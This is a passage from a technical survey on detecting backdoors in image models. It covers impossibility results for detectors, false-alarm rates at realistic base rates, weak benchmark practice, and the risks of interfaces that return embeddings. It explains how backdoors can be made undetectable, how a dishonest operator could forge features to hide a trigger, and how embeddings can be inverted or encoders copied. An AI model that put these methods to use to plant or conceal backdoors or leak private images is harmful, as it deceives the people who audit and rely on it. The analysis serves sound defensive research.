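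Most of the attacks in earlier sections are far less subtle. A stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" almost never occurs in clean data, so the distance between the attacker's distribution and the clean one is close to 1. Pichler and colleagues therefore restrict the attacker to distributions at a distance of at least 1 − β from the clean one, where β can be very small, and ask how well a Type 2 detector would perform.

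If the number of possible examples is infinite and β is above zero, then for any detector of Type 0, 1 or 2 there is some clean distribution and some attack against which the detector does no better than guessing, however many extra clean examples it has. The same reasoning applies to sample detection. If a clean image from a clean model and a triggered image from a backdoored one are equally likely, no detector of these types can guarantee an error rate below 50%.

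### A million images, and then all of them

This can happen even when the distributions barely overlap. Suppose there are a million possible images, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of them and draws the whole training set from those, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.999. A Type 3 detector has the list of 1,000 and can detect the attack with near certainty from one image. A Type 2 detector doesn't have the list, so it can detect the attack only from repeated images. In a sample of ten training images, there are no repeats about 96% of the time, and the sample then looks like clean data.

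For a finite number of possible examples, written |X|, an error rate of α requires at least

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α) )

training examples, using natural logarithms. With a million images, β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 40.

Real images are far more numerous. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, each of which can take 256 levels, so there are

256³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁷³⁹⁸

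possible images. With the same α and β, a detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images to be reliable against every attack. CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Of the datasets that Pichler and colleagues examined, only small tables of measurements come within reach.

They also prove a result in the other direction. A Type 2 detector with error rate α exists whenever

α > 2|X| exp( −2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|² )

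If each example could take only ten values and 10% of the examples were poisoned, about 26,500 examples would be enough for an error rate of 10%. With so few possible values, the detector could count how often each one occurs.

The theorem does not show that a simple trigger, such as a yellow square, is hard to find. It gives a separate attack for each detector, not one attack that evades them all. It also allows any distribution of clean images, including one in which every pattern of random noise is as likely as a photograph of a road. Real photographs make up a tiny and highly structured part of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios, and they conclude that a detector has to be built around assumptions about the attack, the data or both.

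They illustrate this with a detector that measures the data along one direction. An attacker who knows the direction can choose a trigger that leaves the distribution of this measurement unchanged. In their example, the attacker altered half of 150 training examples, and the detector's statistical test found nothing unusual (p = 0.24). A detector that measured along another direction might have found the attack, but a new attacker could prepare for that direction too.

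They also show that knowing the attack adds little if the possible distributions are limited enough for a defender to learn to recognise out-of-distribution data. In that case, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as a Type 3 detector. For photographs, though, nobody knows how to write down a suitable limit.

### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoors that each evade every efficient detector, meaning any detector whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs depend on unproved assumptions of the kind that cryptographers use.

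| What the defender has | Networks covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient defender who sends queries will find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs also doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

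This first result is a good argument for giving defenders access to more than a model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide that backdoor from someone who can read the network, so a defender with the weights may be able to see that the network contains something it shouldn't.

The other two results remove that advantage for particular kinds of network. For these, no efficient defender can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. The defender can compute the internal features from the weights, so no efficient test of those features can work either. Goldwasser and colleagues say the spectral method, for example, would fail.

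The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In the planted clique problem, a coin toss determines whether each pair of people in a group are friends, and the task is to tell whether someone has then secretly made k of them all friends with one another. Researchers believe no efficient method can do this if k is smaller than the square root of the number of people.

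A third problem, sparse PCA, links planted cliques to networks. The task is to detect whether a cloud of random points has extra spread along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. If the extra spread is large, the spectral method will find it. If it is small, the defender may have to search for the right coordinates, and there are more than 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 27 coordinates out of 768.

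These assumptions could turn out to be false. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed new mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards. Much post-quantum cryptography is based on lattice problems, while the planted clique problem is a separate matter. If someone found an efficient solution to one of these problems, the proof that relies on its difficulty would no longer hold.

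The two results about full access also apply to much simpler networks than modern image models. These have a single hidden layer with random weights that stay fixed during training, while training adjusts all of a vision transformer's many layers. The theorems are about model detection, where the defender has no triggered input to examine. Once the attacker uses either backdoor, anyone who sees a single triggered input can learn the secret and activate the backdoor on other inputs.

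Three papers from 2026 study whether backdoors in modern networks can be undetectable. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues prove that they can be in pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard and that the backdoored model is compared with an honest model whose weights have had random noise added. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector, but only for deep networks that meet certain conditions, including a random first layer that training leaves unchanged. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that their backdoors in ordinary convolutional networks and vision transformers are undetectable.

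The comparison matters in the first of these. A buyer wants to know whether a model differs from what honest training would have produced, and honest training doesn't normally end by adding noise to the weights. Nobody has yet proved that a backdoor in a normally trained vision transformer can be undetectable in that sense.

### When chance picks the trigger

A defender who checks incoming images can examine any image that contains the trigger, which the undetectability theorems don't account for. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game in which a function that outputs 0 or 1 represents the model.

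1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an honest function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks one ordinary input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random ordinary input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

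Defence is possible only because the trigger is chosen at random in step 2. If the attacker could choose it, f and f* could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell which one had the backdoor.

With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane it is 3, because lines can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but can't split any four points in every way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so in this setting defence is as hard as learning.

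The defender wins by learning the function again. With a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the defender draws about 2,000 ordinary inputs, records the supplied function's answers, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The sample has less than a one in five chance of including any input on which the backdoor changed the answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's own answer, the input is probably the trigger. With enough repetitions, the proof limits the error to about 1.5%. This strategy uses only the function's answers, not its internal features.

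However, it can take an impractical amount of time. For defenders with limited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that any class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend. They also prove that some classes are efficient to defend but not to learn, in an idealised setting where all programs can consult the same random function. They conjecture that this also holds outside that setting, if one-way functions exist.

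### Counting the questions in a decision tree

In the paper's most natural example of an easy defence, the defender does look inside the function. The function is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. An input has a 1 in 2ᵗ chance of reaching any particular leaf that lies t tests deep, so fewer than one input in 1,000 needs 20 or more tests.

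Suppose that the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰. Then the numbers of questions the trigger needs in the honest tree and in the backdoored tree must add up to at least 40, because otherwise the trees would disagree too often. Since the trigger was picked at random, it almost certainly needs fewer than 20 questions in the honest tree, and therefore more than 20 in the backdoored one. The defender can count the questions and flag any input that needs 20 or more. This takes only one run of the tree, which is much less computation than learning the tree, but someone who saw only the answer couldn't count the questions.

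A defender cannot always find a backdoor by looking for steps in the calculation that behave unusually. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample found by Thomas Read. It is a logical formula that gives the wrong answer on exactly one input, the trigger, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. The trigger therefore gives no gate a rare combination. The defender can rewrite the formula in an equivalent form where one part is active almost only on the trigger. The backdoor is visible in the behaviour of a single part only in this second version.

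An attacker can also make the rewriting infeasible. An obfuscator scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it started from. If efficient obfuscators and one-way functions exist, then no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits. Even with the circuit's full description and the trigger itself, the defender does hardly better than guessing.

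Neural networks can imitate logic circuits, so this limit could in principle apply to them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, so it is less of a worry when the attacker can only poison data than when a supplier can write the weights directly.

The positive results are harder to apply to image models than the negative one. In the game, the trigger is an ordinary input chosen at random, whereas a real attacker deliberately chooses something rare, such as a Post-it. This choice makes the attacker stronger, so the impossibility result still holds, but the guarantees for the defender don't carry over.

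### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an undetectable backdoor need not be permanent. They compare removing one to washing hands without first checking for germs.

The method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. A user who wants 7 + 5 can pick a random number, say 40, and ask for 7 + 40, which is 47, and 5 − 40, which wraps around to 65. The user then asks for 47 + 65 and gets 12. Because the user never asks for 7 + 5, it doesn't matter whether the program gets that sum wrong. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

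Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in machine learning models, even if the attacker chooses the input. The defender needs only the model's answers and makes no assumption about how the attacker built it. The proof does assume that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain other simple functions, such as a shallow decision tree. There is no obvious reason why the correct label of a photograph should be such a simple function of its pixels. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

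More familiar remedies can also fail. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how much the trigger changes the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a trigger that changes the input more. Retraining may not help either, since an attacker can build a network that gradient-based training leaves unchanged.

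A customer who hires a training platform could instead demand a mathematical proof that the platform ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because an attacker who controls only those numbers can still plant the backdoors in random Fourier feature networks.

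## What reported detection rates mean in deployment

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends both on its true and false positive rates and on how many incoming images carry a trigger. In ordinary use almost none do, so almost all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches nearly every triggered image.

### One triggered image in 10,000

Suppose a website runs every upload through a CLIP model with the BadCLIP backdoor, and one upload in 10,000 carries the trigger. In the original tests by Huang and colleagues, BackdoorIDS caught 95.84% of the triggered images for this attack and flagged 25.76% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would probably catch the one triggered upload in 10,000, but it would also flag about 2,576 clean ones. DetectViT, which caught 100% of triggered images and flagged 0.17% of clean ones on the same attack, would flag about 17 clean uploads.

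If p is the share of images that carry a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

| Detector | Share of images with a trigger | False alarms per triggered image | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS | 5%, as in the tests | 4.9 | 16% |
| BackdoorIDS | 1 in 10,000 | 2,576 | 0.04% |
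| DetectViT | 5%, as in the tests | 0.03 | 97% |
| DetectViT | 1 in 10,000 | 17 | 5.6% |

Both tests put triggers on 5% of the images, which is 500 times the share in this example. The high share is sensible because measuring a true positive rate requires many triggered images. But a reader who saw only DetectViT's test results, with 2,500 real alarms and about 80 false ones, might wrongly expect a similar ratio in deployment.

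The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since an attacker might send one image a year or thousands in a day. If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false. The false positive rate in that case may also differ from the two reported rates, which come from clean images given to a backdoored model.

If one image in 10,000 contains a trigger, even a detector that catches every triggered image needs a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low takes around 30,000 clean images, because a detector that flags none of n clean images could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). The BadCLIP test had 47,500 clean images. The BadVision test had only 1,900, so even a detector that flagged none of them could raise as many as 16 false alarms per triggered image.

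Detecting more kinds of trigger also produces more false alarms. DetectViT needs its second score to detect faint overlays. Without that score, it still caught every BadCLIP image and flagged only 0.02% of the clean ones. That is 2 false alarms per triggered image, compared with 17 when the score is included.

### What 183 papers tested

These calculations assume that a detector's rates stay the same outside the laboratory. Abad and colleagues examined how researchers arrive at such rates. They read 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences, and then ran 16 of the defences themselves. Their more than 3,000 experiments combined five attacks, four types of network, three datasets and several poisoning rates, including zero.

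More than 73% of the papers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The five most common attacks date from 2021 or earlier. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

Abad and colleagues found that 58% of the papers they counted consider an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence, although their introduction says researchers almost never test against one. Considering such an attacker can mean anything from trying one quick variation to making a serious attempt to break the defence.

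### From CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K

Three of the defences tested on ImageNet-1K work on internal features. Spectral signatures filters the training images, Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, and NAD is meant to erase the backdoor from a trained network. The table compares them with Metasift, which searches for a clean subset of the training data. Each range covers poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, with results averaged over attacks and networks. Without an attack or defence, average accuracy was about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

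| Defence | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41–95% | 47–58% | 84–98% | 14–16% |
| NAD | 21–33% | 62–65% | 43–50% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18–27% | 48–55% | 2–12% | 12–15% |
| Metasift | 8–68% | 9–13% | 0.1–1.4% | 71% |

On ImageNet-1K, all three feature-based defences ruined the model, and spectral signatures also failed to stop the attack. Metasift was the only defence that worked there, although it was one of the worst on CIFAR-100. A buyer who had seen only the CIFAR-100 results would have chosen NAD.

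These results don't show that features become useless on large datasets. With 1,000 classes, 0.1% accuracy is no better than guessing, so NAD seems to have destroyed the network rather than merely failed to repair it. The attack success rate after NAD averaged 50% even on unpoisoned data. That average could come from networks that give the same answer to every image, since each would have a success rate of either 0% or 100%, and an even mixture would average 50%. Spectral signatures also left accuracy at 0.1% on unpoisoned data, which the removal of some training images is unlikely to explain.

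Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. Some runs also crashed or timed out, so the averages don't all cover the same cases. The table is a fair guide to what happens when someone runs the published code on a harder problem, but a poor one to what an expert could achieve with the same idea. It doesn't cover the newer detectors for vision encoders, such as BackdoorIDS and DetectViT.

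### How clean models fare

Most models that a buyer checks presumably have no backdoor, yet researchers often leave clean models out of their tests. Pichler and colleagues observed in 2024 that the results for almost all defence strategies covered only backdoored models, with no false positive rate for clean ones. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model. Their own trial of three model detectors, as they describe it, used ten poisoned models and no clean ones.

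A detection rate reported without a false positive rate can hide a useless detector. Yang and colleagues ran two published methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, on clean CIFAR-10 models. UNICORN flagged 48% of them as backdoored, and BTI-DBF flagged all of them because it always outputs the most likely target class, even when there is no backdoor. When Yang and colleagues added a strict threshold so that BTI-DBF could classify a model as clean, it still flagged 60% of the clean models, and its detection rate for a simple patch attack fell from 72% to 12%.

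BTI-DBF may still help someone who already knows that a model has a backdoor find the target class. It identifies the right class out of ten in 72% of cases, which is far better than chance. But a buyer can't use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

The base rate matters for models as well as for images. Yang and colleagues' best detector, MMBD with a penalty for ordinary class features, caught 92% of models with the patch backdoor and flagged 4% of clean ones. If one model in 100 on a public hub had this backdoor, about 19% of the detector's alarms would be real. The 4% is uncertain because it comes from five runs on each of ten clean models. A detector that flagged none of ten clean models could have an actual false positive rate of 26%.

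### The same detector with different settings

An attacker who can plant a backdoor by poisoning little of the training data has no reason to poison more. In Yang and colleagues' tests, poisoning 0.1% of CIFAR-10 with a small patch gave an attack success rate of 99.9%. At that rate, UNICORN detected backdoors with 54% accuracy and BTI-DBF with 72%. The papers that introduced the two methods had reported 95% and 100%, respectively, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

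Those figures come from different groups and models, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole gap. But when Yang and colleagues varied the rate with their own detector, raising it from 1% to 10% increased detection from 36% to 88% for an attack that hides its trigger in slight changes to an image's colour levels.

The attacker can also add triggered images with correct labels, which teach the model to respond to the trigger only on certain classes. In one test, adding a number of these images equal to 0.3% of the training set cut the detection rate from 96% to 46%, while the attack success rate fell only from 92% to 89%.

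Even apparently identical tests can produce different false positive rates. BackdoorIDS's rate on BadCLIP was 25.76% in its own paper and 16.88% when Huang and colleagues reran it as a baseline for DetectViT. The network, dataset and number of triggered images were the same, and the random order of masking barely affects the rate, so some other setting must have changed. For the website, these rates would mean 2,576 and 1,688 false alarms per triggered image.

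Chance affects the results of some other defences more. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, though clean accuracy was stable for most.

### Setting the threshold

A user can choose the detection threshold based on how many false alarms they can handle. If a website receives a million uploads a day and its staff can review 100 flagged images, the false positive rate has to be about 0.01%. The threshold should then be the score that one clean image in 10,000 exceeds.

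A small reference set isn't enough to estimate the score that only 0.01% of clean images exceed. DetectViT uses 128 clean images, so the highest score among them gives some information about the top 1% of scores but almost none about the top 0.01%. Its rule of three standard deviations instead assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. To reach a false positive rate of 0.01%, the user would need about 3.7 standard deviations and would have to rely on that assumption even further into the tail.

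A detection threshold that assumes clean scores are normally distributed may raise more false alarms than intended. In the TrojViT test, 0.91% of the clean scores lay more than three standard deviations from their mean, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. If the extra scores are above the mean, a threshold set three standard deviations above it would raise more than three times as many false alarms as expected.

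The website could set its threshold on a large sample of its own uploads, but someone would first have to check the highest-scoring ones for triggers. In a sample of 30,000, a threshold that flags 0.01% of images is roughly the third-highest score. If one upload in 10,000 has the trigger, the sample would contain about three triggered images, and their scores could determine the threshold.

The right threshold also depends on how much damage an attack would do. If reviewing an image costs 10 cents and one image in 10,000 contains a trigger, the website would spend about $269 on reviews for each triggered image that BackdoorIDS caught, and $1.80 for each one that DetectViT caught. Spending $269 might be reasonable for a system that controls entry to a building, but not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

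### What the clean images should look like

The reference set should resemble the images the system will receive in deployment, including difficult ones. For a sign recogniser, that means signs in snow, at night and with harmless stickers, taken with the same kind of camera and compressed in the same way.

A badly chosen reference set may raise the false positive rate without lowering the detection rate. When DetectViT used 64 STL-10 images as its reference set, its false positive rate on BadCLIP rose to 9.20%, or 920 false alarms per triggered image instead of 17. It still caught every triggered image, so a user who checked only the detection rate would not notice the increase.

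With 100 clean images per class, Yang and colleagues' model detector flagged no clean models. With one image per class, it flagged 30% of them, while its detection rate for the patch attack fell only from 96% to 84%. Yang and colleagues also blurred the clean images, altered their colours, and mislabelled up to 30% of them. Detection of the patch attack never fell below 90%, but these tests covered only backdoored models, so they don't show whether false alarms increased.

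Compression can prevent detection. BackdoorIDS stopped detecting BadCLIP's triggered images when Huang and colleagues saved them at a JPEG quality below 40 out of 100. A website that compresses uploads before checking them should test the detector on compressed images.

### What to do with a flagged image

If the website rejected every image that BackdoorIDS flagged, it would turn away a quarter of its honest users. It could instead send flagged images to a second detector, for example by running DetectViT on every image and BackdoorIDS only on those DetectViT flags. If the two detectors' mistakes were independent, the combined false positive rate on BadCLIP would be 0.17% × 16.88% ≈ 0.03%, or about 3 false alarms per triggered image, and the pair would catch 93% of triggered images. BackdoorIDS, the slower method, would have to examine only about 18 images in every 10,000.

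The two methods' mistakes may well be correlated, because both look for signs that one part of the picture dominates the encoder's attention. For example, both might wrongly flag a photograph with a single small object in an empty field. Nobody has reported a test of the two methods combined.

A human reviewer should see the model's answer next to the image, because someone who misses a faint overlay will still notice that the model has called a dog an aeroplane. Huang and colleagues' results for DRUPE on traffic signs suggest how much this could help. BackdoorIDS flagged 523 triggered images and 2,138 clean ones. The model had classified 74% of those clean images correctly, so a reviewer could dismiss them at once. That would leave about 470 images on which the backdoor had worked and about 560 false alarms, which are clean images that the model misclassified and that the owner may want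 to know about anyway.

The website can also count how many flagged images the model assigns to each class. In 200,000 uploads with 20 triggered ones, DetectViT would raise about 340 false alarms. If these were spread evenly over 1,000 classes, most classes would have none, and 20 flagged images all classified as "banana" would stand out. Real false alarms may cluster in a few classes, so the website would first need to know how many each class usually gets. Counting doesn't help against an attacker who sends only one image.

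If the evidence points to a real trigger, the owner should keep the image so they can test the model by pasting the suspected trigger onto other pictures and checking whether the model's answer changes in the same way.

### What a convincing test would contain

Abad and colleagues recommend testing different kinds of attack, network and dataset, giving every defence the same amount of tuning, repeating the runs, and reporting running time and behaviour without an attack. For a detector that someone intends to deploy, a convincing test would include:

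- Clean models, trained in the same way as the backdoored ones. Showing that a model detector's false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 of them, even if it flags none.
- Tens of thousands of clean images from the intended use, given to both clean and backdoored models.
- A threshold fixed before anyone looks at the triggered images.
- The lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still works, as well as the usual 5% or 10%.
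- Attackers who know the detector and make repeated attempts to evade it, with the attack success rate for each attempt.
- The number of false alarms per real one at several plausible base rates.

Since no detector can work against every possible attack, the test should also state which attacks it covers.

Such tests take a lot of computing time. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days for 2,798 successful runs. They propose that researchers maintain a public list of baseline results, so that new papers don't have to repeat old experiments. A shared collection of several hundred clean models would similarly help research on model detectors, because every group could measure its false positive rate on them without training its own.

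## The risks of an interface that returns features

Someone who runs a model on their own computer knows where its features came from, but the customer of a service has to trust the operator. A dishonest operator can send features that the model never computed. Even genuine features can reveal the contents of a private photograph or help a competitor copy the model.

### Features from a different model

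Suppose a dishonest operator runs a sign recogniser with the yellow-square backdoor and offers customers the embedding of every image. The operator also keeps a clean encoder. When a customer submits a photo of a stop sign with a Post-it on it, the operator returns the backdoored model's answer, "speed limit", with the clean encoder's embedding, so the customer's detector finds nothing wrong. Because the operator knows the trigger, it can forge features only for triggered images and return the true ones for all other images.

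A customer who has the classification head can catch this crude version. They feed the embedding through the head, get "stop", and see that it doesn't match the service's answer. A more careful operator would send the embedding of a real speed-limit sign, which passes that check. DeDe might still detect that the embedding doesn't fit the picture, but an operator who knows which tests a customer runs can adjust the embedding until it passes.

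An honest operator that has unknowingly bought a backdoored model has no reason to forge the features it returns. Forgery matters when the operator planted the backdoor or wants to conceal it. The customer then needs separate evidence that the features came from the model in use.

Publishing the model's weights is the simplest way to tie the returned features to the answer, because anyone can then recompute both for an image and compare them with what the service returned. The features may differ slightly because machines round differently, but the label should match. Someone who can do this for every image doesn't need the service's features, so the check mainly suits customers who can rerun only a few images.

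An operator that wants to keep its weights secret could give them to one trusted party, which recomputes the features for a random sample of requests. If that party checks 1% of requests, an operator that forges features for 500 images has less than a 1% chance of going undetected, but one that forges them for a single image has a 99% chance. The operator must not be able to choose or predict the sample.

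*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on training. A client hires several cloud providers, has them repeat randomly chosen parts of the training run, and compares the resulting models. When half of the providers each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the dishonest ones. It assumes that the providers don't collude. Features should be easier to check than training, because randomness makes even honest training runs differ, while the same weights and image should give nearly the same features.

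### Proving which model produced the features

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator keep its weights secret from everyone. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each result it sends a proof that the committed model computes this output from this image, which the customer can check without seeing the weights. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), zkCNN, a proof system for convolutional networks, should guarantee that an operator cannot produce a valid proof for a prediction that the committed model doesn't make.

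That guarantee covers only the predicted label, so the operator can still invent the embedding. A backdoor detector would need one proof that covers both. zkCNN can also prove a model's accuracy, but its designers give no security definition for that part, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* concludes that the guarantee is not fully clear. No proof of this kind shows that the committed model is clean, because a backdoored model can also produce valid proofs.

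The main obstacle is the cost of making the proof. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports these average times for one block of a transformer:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Make the proof | 40.9 seconds |
| Check the proof | 0.18 seconds |
| Recompute the block with the weights | 0.09 seconds |

Generating the proof takes about 450 times as long as the computation it proves. Checking it takes twice as long as recomputing the block, so the proof is useful only to someone who can't have the weights. ViT-Base has 12 blocks. If each took as long to prove as the one in this test, a proof for one image would take about eight minutes, though this is a rough estimate because blocks differ in size. BackdoorIDS uses 190 masked copies of each image, so it would need about 26 hours of proving per image.

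Proofs for larger models are possible in principle. *ZKTorch* (2025) proves the output of every model in a standard benchmark suite for small devices, including a ResNet-50, on a single server, though one with 4 terabytes of memory. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can handle DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, while the size of the proof and the time to check it stay constant. A constant checking time helps the customer, but it doesn't reduce the computation the operator needs to produce the proof.

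*Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offers proofs of inference. It reports that the overhead of such proofs for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, is orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. Image encoders are much smaller, so proofs for an occasional audit may become practical long before proofs for every request.

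Secure hardware avoids most of this work. A processor with a secure enclave runs the model in protected memory and signs a statement identifying the program and weights it loaded. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and that nobody has found a way into the enclave. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

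### What an embedding reveals about a photograph

A photograph's embedding becomes a privacy risk when it reaches someone other than the customer who uploaded the photograph, such as an auditor who screens customers' uploads or a thief who copies a log. Customers learn nothing private from the embeddings of their own photographs.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, recovered the content of pictures from embeddings produced by Gemini, Cohere, Nomic and CLIP, without using the encoders that made them. They mapped the embeddings into the space of a model they controlled, then used publicly available AI models to describe the result. The method recovered nearly half of the objects in the pictures. For the general scene, the F1 score, which combines completeness and accuracy and has a maximum of 1, was between about 0.75 and 0.88. Relations between objects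 were harder to recover, and some of the describing models scored below 0.1 on them.

Faces are better protected, unless the encoder was built to recognise them. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), George, Yeh and colleagues at the identity-verification company Persona tried to rebuild faces from embeddings, then used separate face recognisers to judge whether the results showed the same person. With embeddings made for face recognition, the results matched 67% to 100% of the time, depending on the method. With CLIP and three other general-purpose encoders, the match rate was between zero and a few per cent.

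They also tested whether embeddings reveal that two photographs show the same person. They aimed for a threshold that would falsely match about one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. On a collection of celebrity photographs, ArcFace, a face recogniser, matched 94% of genuine pairs. CLIP matched up to 19.8%, and the other general-purpose encoders stayed below 10%. The test had only about 6,400 pairs of strangers, too few to measure a false match rate that low, so these percentages are imprecise, but CLIP embeddings are clearly not anonymous.

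An operator could remove some of this information before returning an embedding. George and colleagues removed the 192 directions, out of 512 in CLIP's embedding, that best distinguished one person from another. The highest match rate on one collection of faces fell from 14.1% to 2.3%, but on the celebrity photographs it fell only from 19.8% to 13.0%. They describe the remaining leakage as near chance, which is hard to accept for the 13.0% figure. CLIP classified ordinary images almost as well as before. They did not test backdoor detection, which might suffer more than classification, because a detector would have little to find if a trigger moved the embedding mainly along the removed directions.

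*TrustCLIP* (2026) reports a greater privacy risk with the same encoder, because a publicly available image generator can rebuild privacy-revealing pictures from CLIP's features. The two results are compatible, because a rebuilt picture can reveal someone's expression or surroundings without showing a recognisable face. *TrustCLIP* trains the features to resist such reconstruction, but this makes them somewhat less useful.

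### Early features are closer to the picture

In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared chat models that have a vision encoder with models that feed image patches almost directly into the language model. They made document pages that each contained a five-character access code and tried to recover the code from the model's visual tokens. They recovered 42 of 48 codes from one model without a vision encoder and 46 of 48 from another. They recovered none from three models with a vision encoder, although they could usually tell where on the page the code was.

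Using a coarser grid, with fewer tokens across each line of text, prevented the attack, but adding noise to the tokens or rounding them did not.

The encoder-based tests used features from the end of the encoder, so they don't show that features from its early layers are safe to return. In ViT-Base, a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours contains 768 numbers, and the first token made from it also contains 768. That first step may therefore lose almost no information, so returning the earliest tokens could reveal almost as much as returning the photograph.

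This is a problem for defenders who want to look deeper into a network, but they don't all need the same data. DetectViT reads attention weights, and none of these papers measures how much those weights leak about an image. But DetectViT reduces them to two scores per layer, so an operator could send 24 scores per image instead of the 28,224 weights behind them. The scores would probably reveal very little about the image, though the customer would have to trust the operator to compute them correctly.

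### Copying an encoder through its interface

A customer can also copy an encoder by sending it images and training another network to return the same vectors. The copy costs much less than the original because the customer doesn't have to repeat the data collection and training. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) showed this with inexpensive models trained to accurately imitate commercial text embeddings from OpenAI and Cohere.

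Some providers make copying harder by altering the vectors, for example by rounding them, keeping only the largest numbers or adding carefully chosen noise. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on image encoders in which such changes cut the accuracy of a copy from 78.12% to 42.07%. The attack introduced in *BESA* identifies the provider's alteration and partly reverses it, which improved the accuracy of copies by up to 24.63% in the paper's tests.

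Alterations such as rounding or noise could also disrupt backdoor detection by hiding the jump that BackdoorIDS looks for or creating a false one. An honest customer is unlikely to know which alteration the provider has applied.

Copying matters more for some encoders than for others. There is no need to copy OpenAI's CLIP through an interface, because its weights are free to download. A company that already sells embeddings has accepted the risk of imitation, and letting customers run detectors on those embeddings adds little to it. The risk increases if the interface also returns attention weights or intermediate activations, which give a copier more to imitate.

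### How a score helps the attacker

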